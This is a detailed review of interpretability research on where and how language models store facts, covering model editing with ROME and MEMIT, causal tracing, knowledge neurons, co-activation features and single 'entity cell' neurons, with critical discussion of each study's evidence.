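Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false facts for a model to learn. They tested 7,500 of these on GPT-2 XL, starting from the original weights for each edit. They counted an edit as successful if the model then gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one, and they ran the same comparison on paraphrases. They also checked whether the true answer remained more probable for "neighbours", other subjects with the same true answer. For example, the model should still place the Louvre in Paris after an edit that changes the Eiffel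 Tower's location.

| Method | New answer preferred | New answer preferred on paraphrases | True answer preferred for neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| Editing knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |

Fine-tuning means training the model further on the new fact. Without a limit, it also changed the answers for many neighbours, and with a limit it often failed on paraphrases. Only ROME did well on all three measures, and it did so in the larger GPT-J too.

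Some edits also had sensible consequences. After Meng and colleagues changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he had worked with the physician Joseph Lister. It still placed the physicist Robert Millikan in astronomy, as it had before the edit. After they changed Liberty Island's location to Scotland, the model described Loch Lomond as nearby. Other edits changed more than they should have. After they changed the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2 to Microsoft, the model described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office.

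The poor result for knowledge neurons is not clear evidence for a distributed code, because the method differs from ROME in what it writes as well as in how many neurons it changes. It changes at most about ten neurons, adding a scaled copy of the answer word's embedding to their output vectors. ROME can change thousands, and it searches for a vector that produces the answer. A fair test would write the same optimised vector through ten neurons and through all 6,400.

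### Does tracing predict where to edit?

Meng and colleagues also tried ROME at every combination of layer and token position. Edits worked best at the subject's last token and generalised best around layer 18, close to where causal tracing had found the strongest MLP effects. The researchers took this to confirm that the MLP blocks around that layer store facts.

That comparison used averages over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked whether tracing an individual fact shows where to edit it. They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J already knew and used ROME to edit each one at nine different layers. At each layer, they compared the fact's tracing effect with the edit's success, measured as the share of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that the edit achieved. For many of the facts, tracing pointed to layers, such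 as 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that editing methods normally use.

Average edit success was 99% at layer 6, the usual choice for GPT-J, and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. At layer 6, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, so facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit there. At most other layers, it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

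The last layer is different because the edit acts at the subject's position, and no attention block follows that layer to carry the result to the end of the prompt. Scores at the other layers were nearly perfect, so this one failure probably accounts for most of the 94.7%, which leaves very little variation for tracing to explain.

That ceiling can't explain the whole result, however. Hase and colleagues also tested three other editing methods and four other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Layer choice explained only 58.5% of the variance on average across these conditions, which left more for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. It added the most when they fine-tuned the model to give the right answer despite a noisy subject, a task designed to resemble causal tracing. The main result also held for GPT-2 XL, for a second dataset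 and when success was measured on paraphrases and neighbours.

Hase and colleagues' proposed explanation is that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". The residual stream is a running sum, so a vector added at one layer can outweigh what other layers contribute. Meng and colleagues had similarly conjectured that any middle block could hold any fact, although in this study the edits also worked well outside the middle layers. Hase and colleagues credit causal tracing with revealing the importance of the last subject token, but argue that finding where a model's activity carries information about the answer is a different question from finding where a new vector can change it.

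### Dormant pathways

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) describe how an edit can work in a block that doesn't store the fact. They studied a finer version of the restoration used in causal tracing. Researchers run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", then change the Colosseum's activations along a single direction to match the Eiffel Tower's. If the answer switches from "Rome" to "Paris", that direction seems to represent the city.

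Suppose two directions in the neurons' activation space are at right angles. Activity along the first is 2 for the Eiffel Tower and 0 for the Colosseum, but W maps this direction to zero, so it can't affect the rest of the model. Makelov and colleagues call such a direction disconnected. The second direction, which they call dormant, has zero activity for both prompts but would push the model towards "Paris" if it were active.

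The Eiffel Tower has the value √2 along the direction halfway between the disconnected and dormant directions, and the Colosseum has 0. Changing the Colosseum's value to match the Eiffel Tower's adds √2 along this halfway direction, which is the same as adding 1 along each of the original two. W discards the change in the disconnected direction, but the change in the dormant direction makes the model output "Paris". The patched activations are (1, 1), whereas the Eiffel Tower prompt produces (2, 0) and the Colosseum prompt produces (0, 0). The intervention has therefore created a signal that the model uses on neither prompt.

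Many changes to an MLP block's neuron activations have no effect on the block's output. GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons per block but only 1,600 dimensions in its residual stream, so the output matrix W must map at least 4,800 dimensions of neuron activity to zero. Activity in those dimensions affects the effective rank of the neurons' activations but nothing downstream.

Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in a task where the model chooses between two names. It was in an MLP layer that earlier work had judged almost irrelevant to the task. They also found the effect in factual recall and connected it to ROME. For a given prompt, changing activity along one direction adds a fixed vector to the block's output. A rank-one edit can add roughly the same vector whenever the subject's key appears. Such an edit could succeed whether or not the block had stored the original fact, which would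 explain why ROME works at so many layers.

This shows that a successful edit can be misleading, but not how often ROME relies on a dormant pathway. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction in the same naming task and confirmed with further experiments that the model uses it. They consider interventions on the residual stream less prone to the illusion than interventions inside an MLP block.

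### One-way edits

Niu and colleagues measured how often editing a fact in one direction also changes it in reverse. For example, a model edited to name Rome as the capital of Canada should also name Canada as the country whose capital is Rome. They applied ROME to GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 7B, using 703 facts of the form "The capital of Canada is Ottawa" and 234 of the form "Ottawa is the capital of Canada". The edits succeeded in at least 96% of cases. When asked the reverse question, GPT-2 XL preferred the answer that fitted the edit in only 24% to 25% of cases, and LLaMA-2 did so in about 33%.

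The ROME formula predicts most of these failures. The edit acts strongly only on inputs that resemble the key for "Canada", and a prompt that begins with "Rome" produces a different key. Meng and colleagues had already acknowledged that their edits work in one direction, so changing both statements takes two edits. The test is also demanding because "Canada" has to overcome the original association between Rome and Italy, which the model still has. The failures count against the idea that ROME fully changes a belief, but they are compatible with an MLP block that stores one-way associations from subjects to their properties.

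Niu and colleagues also tested related wordings of the answer. After changing the field of the philosopher Anaxagoras from philosophy to linguistics, they checked whether the model would call him a linguist rather than a philosopher. Over 568 such edits, GPT-2 XL preferred the new occupation 52% of the time and LLaMA-2 58%. Part of this failure may come from the way ROME chooses v, because it penalises changes to what the model predicts after "Anaxagoras is a", the same words as the test prompt.

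That reason doesn't apply to every failure. One edit made GPT-2 XL recommend a lawyer for "my toothache", but the model still recommended a dentist for "my tooth pain". In other work that Niu and colleagues cite, editing methods succeeded about 90% of the time on paraphrases, but only about 50% when the question required a further step, such as naming the city where someone studied after an edit changed their university.

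Niu and colleagues also tried to edit grammar. ROME could make GPT-2 XL continue "The authors near the taxi drivers" with "is" instead of "are", but the change didn't carry over to "The pilots near the taxi drivers". They also searched BERT for knowledge neurons that help it choose between words such as "this" and "these", and found a single neuron that was important for both "these" and "those". Silencing it lowered the probability of plural words and also affected "scattered", which isn't grammatically plural but often appears with plural nouns. But silencing neurons of this kind reversed at most 5.2% of BERT's choices. Both methods can therefore affect grammatical patterns as well as facts, which is one reason Niu and colleagues deny that MLP weights store knowledge.

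The neurons a search finds may also depend on how the question about a fact is worded. In *Knowledge Localization*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) used statistical tests and edits to show that some facts have no fixed set of knowledge neurons. They propose that these neurons are tied to the query rather than to the fact, which would help explain why an edit made with one wording can fail with another.

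Niu and colleagues still think that understanding a model's mechanisms can help with editing, and they take Hase and colleagues to suggest otherwise. They expect that studying the whole path to an answer, including attention, will lead to better edits than changing MLP weights alone.

### Collateral damage

The side effects of an edit could provide more direct evidence about shared patterns, because an edit to one fact should also affect other facts that share its neurons. In the six-country code, a ROME edit to France's capital also acts on Japan, Egypt, Peru and Kenya at a quarter of its full strength, and on Norway at half strength in the opposite direction.

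In GPT-2 XL, a single ROME edit barely lowered the score for neighbours. This is weak evidence against shared neurons, because ROME uses C to limit spillover between overlapping keys.

Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, looked for damage in a small model whose facts they controlled completely. They invented 2,048 entities and arranged all of them in three rings, in a different random order each time. Each fact named the entity one to four steps clockwise or anticlockwise from another in one of the rings, which gave 24 relations. They trained a two-layer transformer on sequences of these facts. The model recalled 94% to 99% of the facts, depending on the ring, and could also combine relations in ways it hadn't seen in training. A map of its internal vectors showed the entities arranged in a ring.

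They then used ROME to change individual facts. Correcting a fact that the model had learned wrongly reduced its recall of other facts by about 22 percentage points on average, even for the rings that the edit didn't concern. When an edit inserted a false fact, the damage depended on how far the new answer was from the true one. Replacing an entity with its immediate neighbour on the ring lowered recall by about 2 points, whereas replacing it with one three or four steps away lowered it by about 75.

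To measure what happened inside the model, Nishi and colleagues listed the distances between all pairs of entity vectors in a matrix D, before and after an edit:

R = ‖D_after − D_before‖ / ‖D_before‖

Here ‖D‖ is the square root of the sum of D's squared entries, and R is zero if every distance stays the same. For false facts, R averaged about 1.8 when the new answer was one step away, 21 to 22 at two steps and 27 to 29 at four. Across the corrective edits, R explained about 90% of the variation in lost accuracy. The researchers call this distortion representation shattering, and they think it happens because the model stores many facts in overlapping patterns.

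Shared weights would explain why the damage spreads to unrelated rings, but overlapping codes alone may not explain how large the damage is. Moving an entity further around the ring may require a larger change to the weights, and a large enough change will damage any network. Comparing each edit with a random change of the same size would help separate these explanations. Nishi and colleagues describe their evidence for a causal link as compelling, but they don't claim to have proved it.

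They also tested successive edits in Llama 3 8B Instruct, because earlier studies of large models had found damage most consistently after many edits. They used MEMIT, a successor to ROME that can change several facts at once, to insert 36 false statements about the calendar in batches of four. One edit, for example, made August the month eight months after January. Accuracy on MMLU-Redux, a general reasoning test, fell gradually as the false answers moved from one to three months away from the true ones, and the ring formed by the model's vectors for the twelve months became more distorted. The number of edits was the same each time, so the growing damage came from the content of the edits. But 36 edits about one topic can't show how damage builds up over thousands of unrelated ones.

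The rings do not show whether the vectors behind them have a low or high effective rank. A perfect circle needs only two dimensions, but Nishi and colleagues drew their maps with Isomap, which preserves distances along a curved surface and can flatten a loop that winds through many dimensions.

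## How are groups of co-active units found, and do they carry facts?

Causal tracing and ROME act on whole vectors, so neither shows which neurons in a block work together when a model recalls a fact. Newer methods search for such groups, either among neurons or among features (directions in activation space). These methods have found many groups that affect a model's output. It is harder to establish that a group carries an individual fact, or that its members have to act together.

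### Three grades of evidence

The weakest evidence that a group of units carries a fact is co-firing, where the units are active together when the model recalls the fact. Group dependence, where silencing the whole group removes the fact, is stronger. The strongest is a joint effect, where the group does something none of its members can do alone.

In the six-country code, neurons 1 and 2 both fire for France, and silencing both leaves a later unit unable to compute "Paris". The same would be true of a network with two neurons dedicated to France. We could tell the two networks apart by switching on one neuron at a time. Either neuron alone puts Paris ahead in the dedicated network, whereas in the six-country code each alone leaves three capitals tied, and only the two together single out Paris.

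The co-activation claim also needs evidence that the same neurons take part in several facts. A joint effect does not show this, because a pair of neurons dedicated to one fact might also work only when both are active.

### Factorising the activity of neurons

Shafran and colleagues look for groups of neurons with semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation (SNMF). They record the activation of every neuron in one MLP block at every token of a collection of texts, which gives a matrix A with one row per neuron and one column per token. SNMF approximates A as the product of two smaller matrices:

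A ≈ ZY

Z has one row per neuron and k columns, and each column is a feature. Y has one row per feature and one column per token, and its entries measure how much each feature contributes at each token. For any one token, the block's activations a are approximately

a ≈ y₁z₁ + y₂z₂ + … + yₖzₖ

where zᵢ is a column of Z and yᵢ is its coefficient at that token. Each column is a co-activation pattern because it contains one number for every neuron. If its coefficient doubles, its contribution to all those neurons doubles too, in fixed proportions. Multiplying the column by the block's output matrix gives the vector that the pattern adds to the residual stream.

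The method is "semi-nonnegative" because the entries of Y can't be negative but those of Z can. A feature is therefore either absent or present to some degree, which tends to make features resemble recognisable parts of the input. Z must allow negative entries because neurons in many models can have negative activations.

The algorithm starts with random matrices, then alternates between solving for the best Z while Y is fixed and multiplying each entry of Y by a nonnegative factor while Z is fixed. It also keeps only the largest 1% of the entries in each column of Z and sets the rest to zero. Gemma-2-2B has 9,216 neurons in each MLP block, so a feature there involves about 92 of them.

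A close fit to A doesn't show that the model uses these groups. The activations in the six-country code form a matrix with four rows and six columns. SNMF can reproduce this matrix exactly with k = 4, by making each neuron its own feature, or with k = 6, by giving each country a feature made of two neurons. Only an intervention on the network could show which description matches how it works. The factorisation doesn't measure effective rank either, because the rank of ZY is limited to k, which the researchers choose and set to 100 in the main tests.

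Shafran and colleagues first tested whether the features respond to consistent concepts in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2 Small. For each feature, they had GPT-4o-mini describe what the most strongly associated tokens had in common, such as being forms of the word "resonate". They then generated five sentences that fitted the description and five neutral ones, and compared how closely the model's activations on each set matched the feature. For more than 75% of the features, the match was closer on the sentences that fitted the description.

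Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a more common way to find features than SNMF. An SAE is a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. SNMF detected concepts about as well as large public SAEs, and better than SAEs with the same number of features and training data.

The researchers used steering to test whether the features had a causal effect. They gave the model the words "I think that", amplified one feature, and had GPT-4o-mini rate how clearly the continuation expressed the concept and how fluent it was. SNMF features did better than SAE features in every layer tested, and often matched or beat a supervised method that subtracts the average activations on neutral sentences from those on sentences about the concept. Steering was still far from reliable. Each rating ran from 0 to 2, and the combined score for SNMF averaged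 between 0.10 and 0.45 in five layers of Llama.

Another experiment found that the features for the seven days of the week in GPT-2 Large shared a core of neurons, and that each day also had some neurons of its own. Amplifying the core raised the scores of all seven day names by 4.7 to 6.0 points, measured before the model converts scores into probabilities. Amplifying a single day's own neurons raised that day's score by 0.5 to 4.5 points and lowered nearly all the others. This is composition in Olah's sense, since the pattern for "Thursday" combines a part shared by all days of the week with a part specific to Thursday.

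These results show that neurons fire together in groups and that amplifying a group changes the output. They don't show that a fact depends on a group, because "Thursday" is a concept rather than a fact triple and the experiments didn't silence any groups. The experiments also compared groups with other groups, not with single neurons, so they don't test whether the neurons in a group have a joint effect. Shafran and colleagues used fewer than 500 features per block, so if a block held thousands of facts, most of them would have to be combinations of these features.

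### Linking features across layers

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, studied the capital, currency and language of ten countries, thirty facts in all. Gemma 2 2B answered every question correctly. Their units were features from public SAEs, which have 16,384 features for the residual stream at each layer.

For each prompt, such as three worked examples followed by "The capital city of China is", they built a network of features. They first kept every feature that was among the five most active at any token. They linked two features in neighbouring layers if their activations across the prompt's tokens had a correlation above 0.9. Then they removed features that fire on more than 1% of tokens in ordinary text, which are usually too general to interpret. The remaining links divided the features into connected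 groups, which they call components.

Usually only two or three components per prompt had a large effect on the output. Deng and colleagues chose the components for each country and relation by hand, after seeing how ablating each one changed the model's answers. The automatic descriptions of the features were a poor guide. For example, none of the components from prompts about Spain had a description that mentioned Spain.

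Ablating a component had the effect its role would suggest. When asked for China's capital, the intact model gave "Beijing" a probability of 97%. Without the China component, its five most likely answers were all European capitals, led by Madrid at 39%. Without the capital component, the probability of "Beijing" fell to 6.4%, behind "the" and "China".

The researchers then tried to replace one fact with another. They ablated the component for the country or relation in the prompt, amplified a different one, and counted how often the model gave the answer that matched the new component. They also replaced the country and relation components together. With a prompt about China's currency, switching to the components for Nigeria and language made the model answer "English" with 96% probability. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with only the most influential feature from each component.

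| Replaced | Success with whole components | Success with one feature |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 96% | 83% |
| Relation | 93% | 83% |
| Both | 90% | 75% |

This is evidence of group dependence. Whole components did better than their strongest members, which is some sign of a joint effect. Deng and colleagues conclude that the model represents concepts across populations of features, but a single feature was enough in most cases, so the advantage of the group is modest.

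Part of that advantage may come from repeating the same intervention at many layers, rather than from combining different pieces of information. A signal for "China" that enters the residual stream early can remain there through many layers. The SAE for each of those layers would then have its own "China" feature, and the method would link these features into one component because they would be almost perfectly correlated. The China component does span nearly all the layers.

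Each component corresponds to a country or a relation rather than a stored fact. Prompts about China's capital and its currency produced the same China component, and each relation's component is the part shared by prompts about that relation for different countries, so thirteen components cover all thirty facts. The components determine which fact the model recalls, but the association between China, capital and Beijing must depend on weights that respond to China and capital together.

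Ten countries are too few to show how a model stores many facts. Each country can have features of its own, while the same three relations recur throughout the experiment. The task therefore tests how the model represents and combines relations more than how thousands of people, places and companies share the same units. Recombination was also less successful in Deng and colleagues' other two tasks. Replacing both components worked 64% of the time for translations of eleven words into three languages, and 19% of the time for transformations of eight verbs, such as giving the past tense.

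Co-activation among SAE features also doesn't imply co-activation among neurons, or the reverse. Training pushes an SAE to use few features at a time, so a fact that involves hundreds of neurons may involve only a handful of features. Ablating the components for one country and relation left the model's accuracy on the other country questions at or near 100%. This suggests that different countries share few features, but they could still share many neurons.

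### Several groups for one fact

An ablation can also miss a group that carries a fact if another group can take its place. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) reported this for knowledge neurons, the MLP neurons that attribution methods link to a fact. It described cases in which two sets of neurons hold the same fact and the model needs at least one set to be active to recall it. It called the neurons in these sets degenerate knowledge neurons, after a term from biology for different structures that can perform the same function.

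Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Cracking Factual Knowledge*, extended the idea from pairs of neurons to sets of any size. Suppose that B₁ to Bₛ are sets of knowledge neurons for one fact, and that P is the probability of the correct answer when only certain sets are active. The sets are degenerate if

P(all sets) ≈ P(Bᵢ) for every i, and P(no sets) is much lower than P(Bᵢ)

Storing a fact in more than one set of neurons differs from simple redundancy because each set can also help store other facts. In the paper's illustration, a set of four neurons and a set of two both store the dominant variant of COVID-19, but the set of four also stores China's capital and the set of two also stores the U.S. capital.

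Chen and colleagues group neurons by the strength of their connections, not by how often they fire together. They define the distance between two neurons in neighbouring layers as one divided by the size of the weight between them. For neurons further apart, they add up these distances along the shortest path. They then gradually raise a distance threshold and merge neurons that fall within it. A group that stays unchanged over a wide range of thresholds becomes a candidate, and they keep the candidates that give the correct answer a high enough probability when active. Transformers don't wire neurons directly to one another, and they acknowledge that their treatment of the weights is a simplification.

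In GPT-2 and LLaMA2-7B, suppressing the sets one after another generally lowered the probability of the correct answer by less than 20% as long as one set remained. Suppressing the last set increased the total drop to about 40% to 60%. This jump was much sharper than with sets from other clustering methods in GPT-2, but only slightly sharper on average in LLaMA2.

The jump is evidence that the fact depends on the neurons as a group, but a relative drop of 40% to 60% weakens the fact without fully removing it. The method also selects sets partly for their ability to produce the answer alone, so some of the pattern follows from the selection. The suppression test doesn't show a joint effect, because it compares whole sets and not the neurons within a set. It also doesn't test whether each set serves other facts, which is the part of the definition that matters most for a distributed code.

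In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues identified the sets from facts dated 2018, then trained the models on new, deliberately false facts dated 2019. Over 80% of the neurons in the sets were among those whose weights changed most, compared with 61% of all knowledge neurons in GPT-2, 52% in LLaMA2, and about 3% or less of random neurons. Training only the neurons in the sets also preserved old facts better than training the whole model. In LLaMA2, accuracy on old facts was 63% rather than 36%, while accuracy on the new facts was almost the same. These neurons therefore seem well suited to taking in new facts, though this doesn't show that they held the old ones.

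Hochman and colleagues found a clearer joint effect, but among layers, which doesn't imply one among neurons. They searched for paths through the model that lose the answer if any layer is removed. When they gave the later layers the finished vector for the subject but replaced the correct states at earlier layers, recall failed for 44.5% of facts in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 56% in Qwen3 8B. The answer to those prompts depended on several states of the subject's vector, not only the last. For about a third of prompts, they could also join the start of one path to the end of another.

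### Features compared with neurons

If the model represents facts as patterns over many neurons, removing a whole pattern should do more damage than removing its neurons one at a time. *The Knowledge Microscope* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE features with knowledge neurons in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using a standard dataset of facts and paraphrases from knowledge-neuron research.

Ablating the most active features in the residual stream just after the MLP blocks lowered the probability of the correct answer by about 85%, roughly 1.9 times the effect of ablating knowledge neurons. Ablating a single feature lowered it by about 60%, three times as much as ablating a single neuron. Ablating features that an SAE extracted from the MLP activations had a slightly weaker effect than ablating those in the residual stream, but a much stronger effect than ablating individual neurons.

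The features from MLP activations are the most relevant to the co-activation claim because each one is a pattern over a block's neurons. Their larger effect fits the idea that the whole pattern matters, but it doesn't yet show a joint effect, because ablating a feature changes many neurons at once and may simply remove more activity. Chen and colleagues also replaced the original activations with the SAE's reconstruction, so reconstruction errors could add to the damage. A fairer test would remove an equal amount of activity in each case, for instance by comparing a feature with a random pattern of the same size over the same neurons.

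A neuron adds only its own output vector to the residual stream, whereas a residual-stream feature includes whatever earlier attention and MLP blocks have added in its direction. One such feature can therefore combine the outputs of many neurons in different layers.

Chen and colleagues also tested how selective the features and neurons are. They chose five relations and varied the share of inputs about them from 0% to 100%. The features associated with those relations became more active as the share rose. The associated neurons were active even at 0%, and their average activation changed little. Neurons that take part in many facts would behave like this, but so would the general-purpose neurons that Balogh found in GPT-2. The researchers tested groups of facts rather than single facts because each fact activates so few features that two facts could look separate by chance.

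In a final experiment, they trained the models on 1,500 invented private facts, such as a person's social security number, and then tried to erase them by setting weights to zero. The neuron method zeroed the output vectors of whole neurons, while the feature method zeroed only the weights most closely linked to the selected features. The feature method made the models fail on about 80% of the private questions and 70% of rephrased ones, compared with 65% and 25% for the neuron method. The models still answered about 70% of unrelated questions correctly after the feature method, but only about 20% after the neuron method. These results show that the facts depended on groups of weights. However, a fact learned in a short burst of extra training may be easier to isolate than one the model met many times in its original training.

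### One fact, several tasks

All these methods look for the units behind an answer to one kind of question. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) tested whether the same units support a fact when the question takes another form. For example, a model might have to name France's capital, pick it from four options, or judge whether "The capital city of France is Paris" is true.

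They first followed 230 facts through 105 saved stages of OLMo-3-7B's training. If every task drew on one shared memory, a model that could recall a fact in one task should also recall it in any other task it had already learned to perform. OLMo-3-7B failed to do so in 47.9% of 1,031 cases, and a 32-billion-parameter model failed in about half.

They then searched other models for the units that support each fact in each task. For every combination, they trained a mask, a list of MLP neurons and attention heads to silence. The training rewarded masks that met four conditions. Silencing the selected units had to remove the answer. Their normal activity had to restore the answer when meaningless characters replaced the subject's name. Neither intervention could have much effect on other facts or on the same fact in other tasks. Finally, the mask had to select as few units as possible.

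For countries' official languages in OLMo-2-7B, silencing the selected units reduced accuracy on the target by 29% to 89%, depending on the task. Accuracy on the same fact in other tasks, and on other facts in the same task, changed by no more than 8%. Copying the units' normal activity into the damaged prompt recovered 69% to 102% of the lost accuracy. Elhelo and colleagues measured these effects with wordings they hadn't used to train the masks, and found similar results in Gemma-2-27B.

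These results show that the model's answers about individual facts depend on a group of units, and that the group's activity can restore an answer. They don't directly show a joint effect, because the tests silence or restore the whole group. The preference for small masks should remove units that add nothing, which suggests that each remaining unit contributes, but only tests of individual units could confirm this.

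The lack of damage to other facts is compatible with a distributed code, because a group of neurons can be specific to one fact even if each neuron in it takes part in many. Suppose that a block has 1,000 neurons and that each fact activates 50 of them at random. Each neuron then takes part in about 5% of all facts. Silencing all 50 neurons for one fact removes its entire pattern, while any other fact loses only 2.5 of its 50 neurons on average.

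The main experiment forced the masks for different tasks to use different units. When Elhelo and colleagues dropped this rule, the neurons for two tasks still overlapped by only 5% on average (the number in both masks divided by the number in either), compared with 0.4% for random selections from the same layers. They conclude that models store facts separately for different tasks. The masks alone are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because mask training still penalised any mask that damaged the fact in other tasks. If the model also had neurons that served a fact in every task, the search would have avoided them. The model's training history doesn't have this problem, but it doesn't show which units are responsible.

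The units for one task can also help with another. Elhelo and colleagues asked Gemma-2-9B which country a landmark is in after silencing the units for that task. Accuracy fell by 20–72% when the model answered immediately, but by only 12–30% when it first reasoned step by step. Silencing another task's units lowered accuracy by at most 8% for immediate answers, but by 11–31% with reasoning. Written reasoning apparently lets the model reach a fact through units it would otherwise use for different questions. A co-activation pattern recorded from one prompt may therefore be only one of several that lead to the same fact.

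## Can single neurons account for factual recall after all?

Methods that search for groups of units tend to find groups, so they could miss cases where one neuron is enough. Several 2026 studies start from single neurons instead. They report that many neurons have a clear meaning, and that one neuron can sometimes determine which person or place a model recalls facts about. These results challenge the pessimism that followed when a Google DeepMind team tried to explain factual recall neuron by neuron in 2023 and largely failed.

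### Athletes and their sports

In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) studied how Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". They used 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football, and for each one the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%. Athletes' names suited their purpose because the model has to recognise "Michael" and "Jordan" together, and because knowing one athlete's sport is little help in guessing another's.

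Google DeepMind first narrowed down where this happens. Attention in layers 0 and 1 brings the first name to the surname's position, MLP blocks in layers 2 to 6 convert the combined name into a vector that encodes the sport, and later attention heads carry the sport to the end of the prompt. The team tested this account by simplifying the model in steps. Replacing everything from layer 16 onwards with a linear formula, built from the weights of one attention head, lowered accuracy from 100% to 98%. When the team also removed the text before the name and the attention outputs from layer 2 onwards, accuracy was 94% with enough MLP layers and 85% with only MLP layers 2 to 6.

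That left five MLP blocks to explain. A single neuron can recognise a full name. If x is 1 when the first name is Michael and y is 1 when the surname is Jordan, then

ReLU(x + y − 1)

is 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for anyone who shares only one of the names. A model could have one such neuron per athlete, but that would use up neurons quickly. Nanda and colleagues tested a more economical scheme, in which each neuron recognises many names and each name activates its own combination of neurons. Those neurons then write out everything the model knows about the person. This is a distributed code much like the six-country example, and it makes predictions that turned out to be wrong.

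One prediction of the single-neuron account is that the same neurons should matter for every fact about a person. Google DeepMind tested this on nine facts about Michael Jordan by setting each neuron in layers 2 to 6 to its average activation, one at a time. A neuron's effect on one fact barely predicted its effect on another. The only two facts with moderately correlated effects were the year Jordan entered the NBA draft and the year of an Olympic appearance, perhaps because both answers are years.

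The scheme also predicts that the neurons recognise the names themselves, rather than receiving a name that earlier layers have already recognised. To test this, the team compared a neuron's average activation a on four kinds of name:

excess = a(Michael Jordan) − a(other Jordans) − a(other Michaels) + a(neither name)

The excess is zero for a neuron that adds up evidence from the two names, and positive for one that responds specially to the combination. Among neurons that act directly on the head that extracts the sport, the neuron's own nonlinear function typically accounted for only about 23% of the excess, and the rest was already present in its input. Cutting the connections between MLP layers also damaged recall, so the layers seem to build on one another's intermediate results. The team could not identify most of those results.

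The one exception was neuron 6045 in layer 5, which responded more to baseball players than to other athletes. Its activation was higher for a random baseball player than for a random non-player about 89% of the time. Setting its activation to the average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, so this corresponds to a typical probability falling from about 85% to 75%. The neuron also fired on "External" in "External Links" and on "goal" in "goalkeeping". One reader suggested that firing on "goal" makes sense because goalkeeping is evidence against American football, which the neuron also suppresses.

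The baseball neuron has a fairly clear role, which is to respond to baseball players in general. It doesn't store any one player's sport, and the model usually still gives the right answer without it.

Nanda and colleagues came to think there may be little interpretable structure in these layers. Learning that Tim Duncan plays basketball doesn't help a model recall that George Brett plays baseball, so training doesn't favor storing the two facts in a form that people can read. The researchers recommended treating the early MLP blocks as a lookup table and studying its output vectors. In a later comment, Nanda described the results as "fairly negative".

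This failure provides only limited support for the co-activation claim. The experiments, which covered one type of fact in one small model, ruled out one simple distributed code but did not establish another. Researchers can also fail to interpret a mechanism for many reasons.

### Neurons that identify a subject

In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (April 2026), Yona, Barzilay and colleagues reported single neurons with much larger effects. They were looking for the equivalent of a "grandmother cell", neuroscientists' name for a hypothetical brain cell that represents one particular person. They searched seven models for these neurons, which they call entity cells, using 200 well-known people, places and other subjects from PopQA, a set of factual questions.

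For each subject, they gave the model phrases such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and recorded every MLP neuron at the last token of the name. They converted each activation into z, the number of standard deviations by which it differed from the neuron's average on 399 general prompts. Each neuron's score was

S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

A neuron whose z averages 10 with a standard deviation of 1 scores 100, while one that averages 12 with a standard deviation of 6 scores 24. Neurons therefore score high when they respond strongly to the subject regardless of what the phrase says about it. The neuron with the highest score became the candidate.

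The clearest results came from Qwen2.5-7B. The search covered all 28 of the model's layers, but for 99% of the subjects the candidate was in the first six. Yona and colleagues then multiplied each candidate's activation by a negative number. With a multiplier of −3, the model's recall of facts about Barack Obama fell from 1 to 0.123 on a normalised scale, while its recall of facts about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. For 131 of the 200 neurons, the intervention caused substantial damage specific to the neuron's subject without disrupting the model.

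This intervention is stronger than ablation because a multiplier of −3 makes the neuron write three times its usual contribution in the opposite direction. That could block recall even if the model could recall the fact without the neuron. The result shows that the neuron has a specific influence, but not that it is necessary for recall.

Switching a neuron on gives better evidence. Yona and colleagues replaced the name in a question with a placeholder, as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and set the vector for X to the average over all the subjects. They then set a single neuron to a value typical of Obama. They tested this on 109 questions that the model could answer when given the real name, and counted a success if the first token of the right answer was among the model's top five predictions.

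| Intervention at the placeholder | Success |
|---|---|
| Average vector only | 1.8% |
| Average vector and another subject's cell | 1.8% |
| Average vector and the correct cell | 63.3% |

Using up to five neurons instead of one raised the number of subjects that passed only from 41 to 42 out of 79. The researchers tried several strengths for each subject and kept the best. The largest strength moved the neuron 200 times as far from its average as the real name would. This makes the success rate optimistic, but it doesn't easily explain why the correct neuron did so much better than another subject's.

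The search usually found the same neuron for a subject when its name was written differently, as with misspellings of "Barack Obama", variants of "FBI", and Paris in different languages. These neurons therefore seem to respond more to a subject's identity than to a particular string of letters. They aren't always unique to one subject, though. Troy and Helen of Troy had the same top neuron, as did Japan and the Empire of Japan. Because the method records activity at the last token, it may have found the neuron for "Troy" when given either Troy or Helen of Troy.

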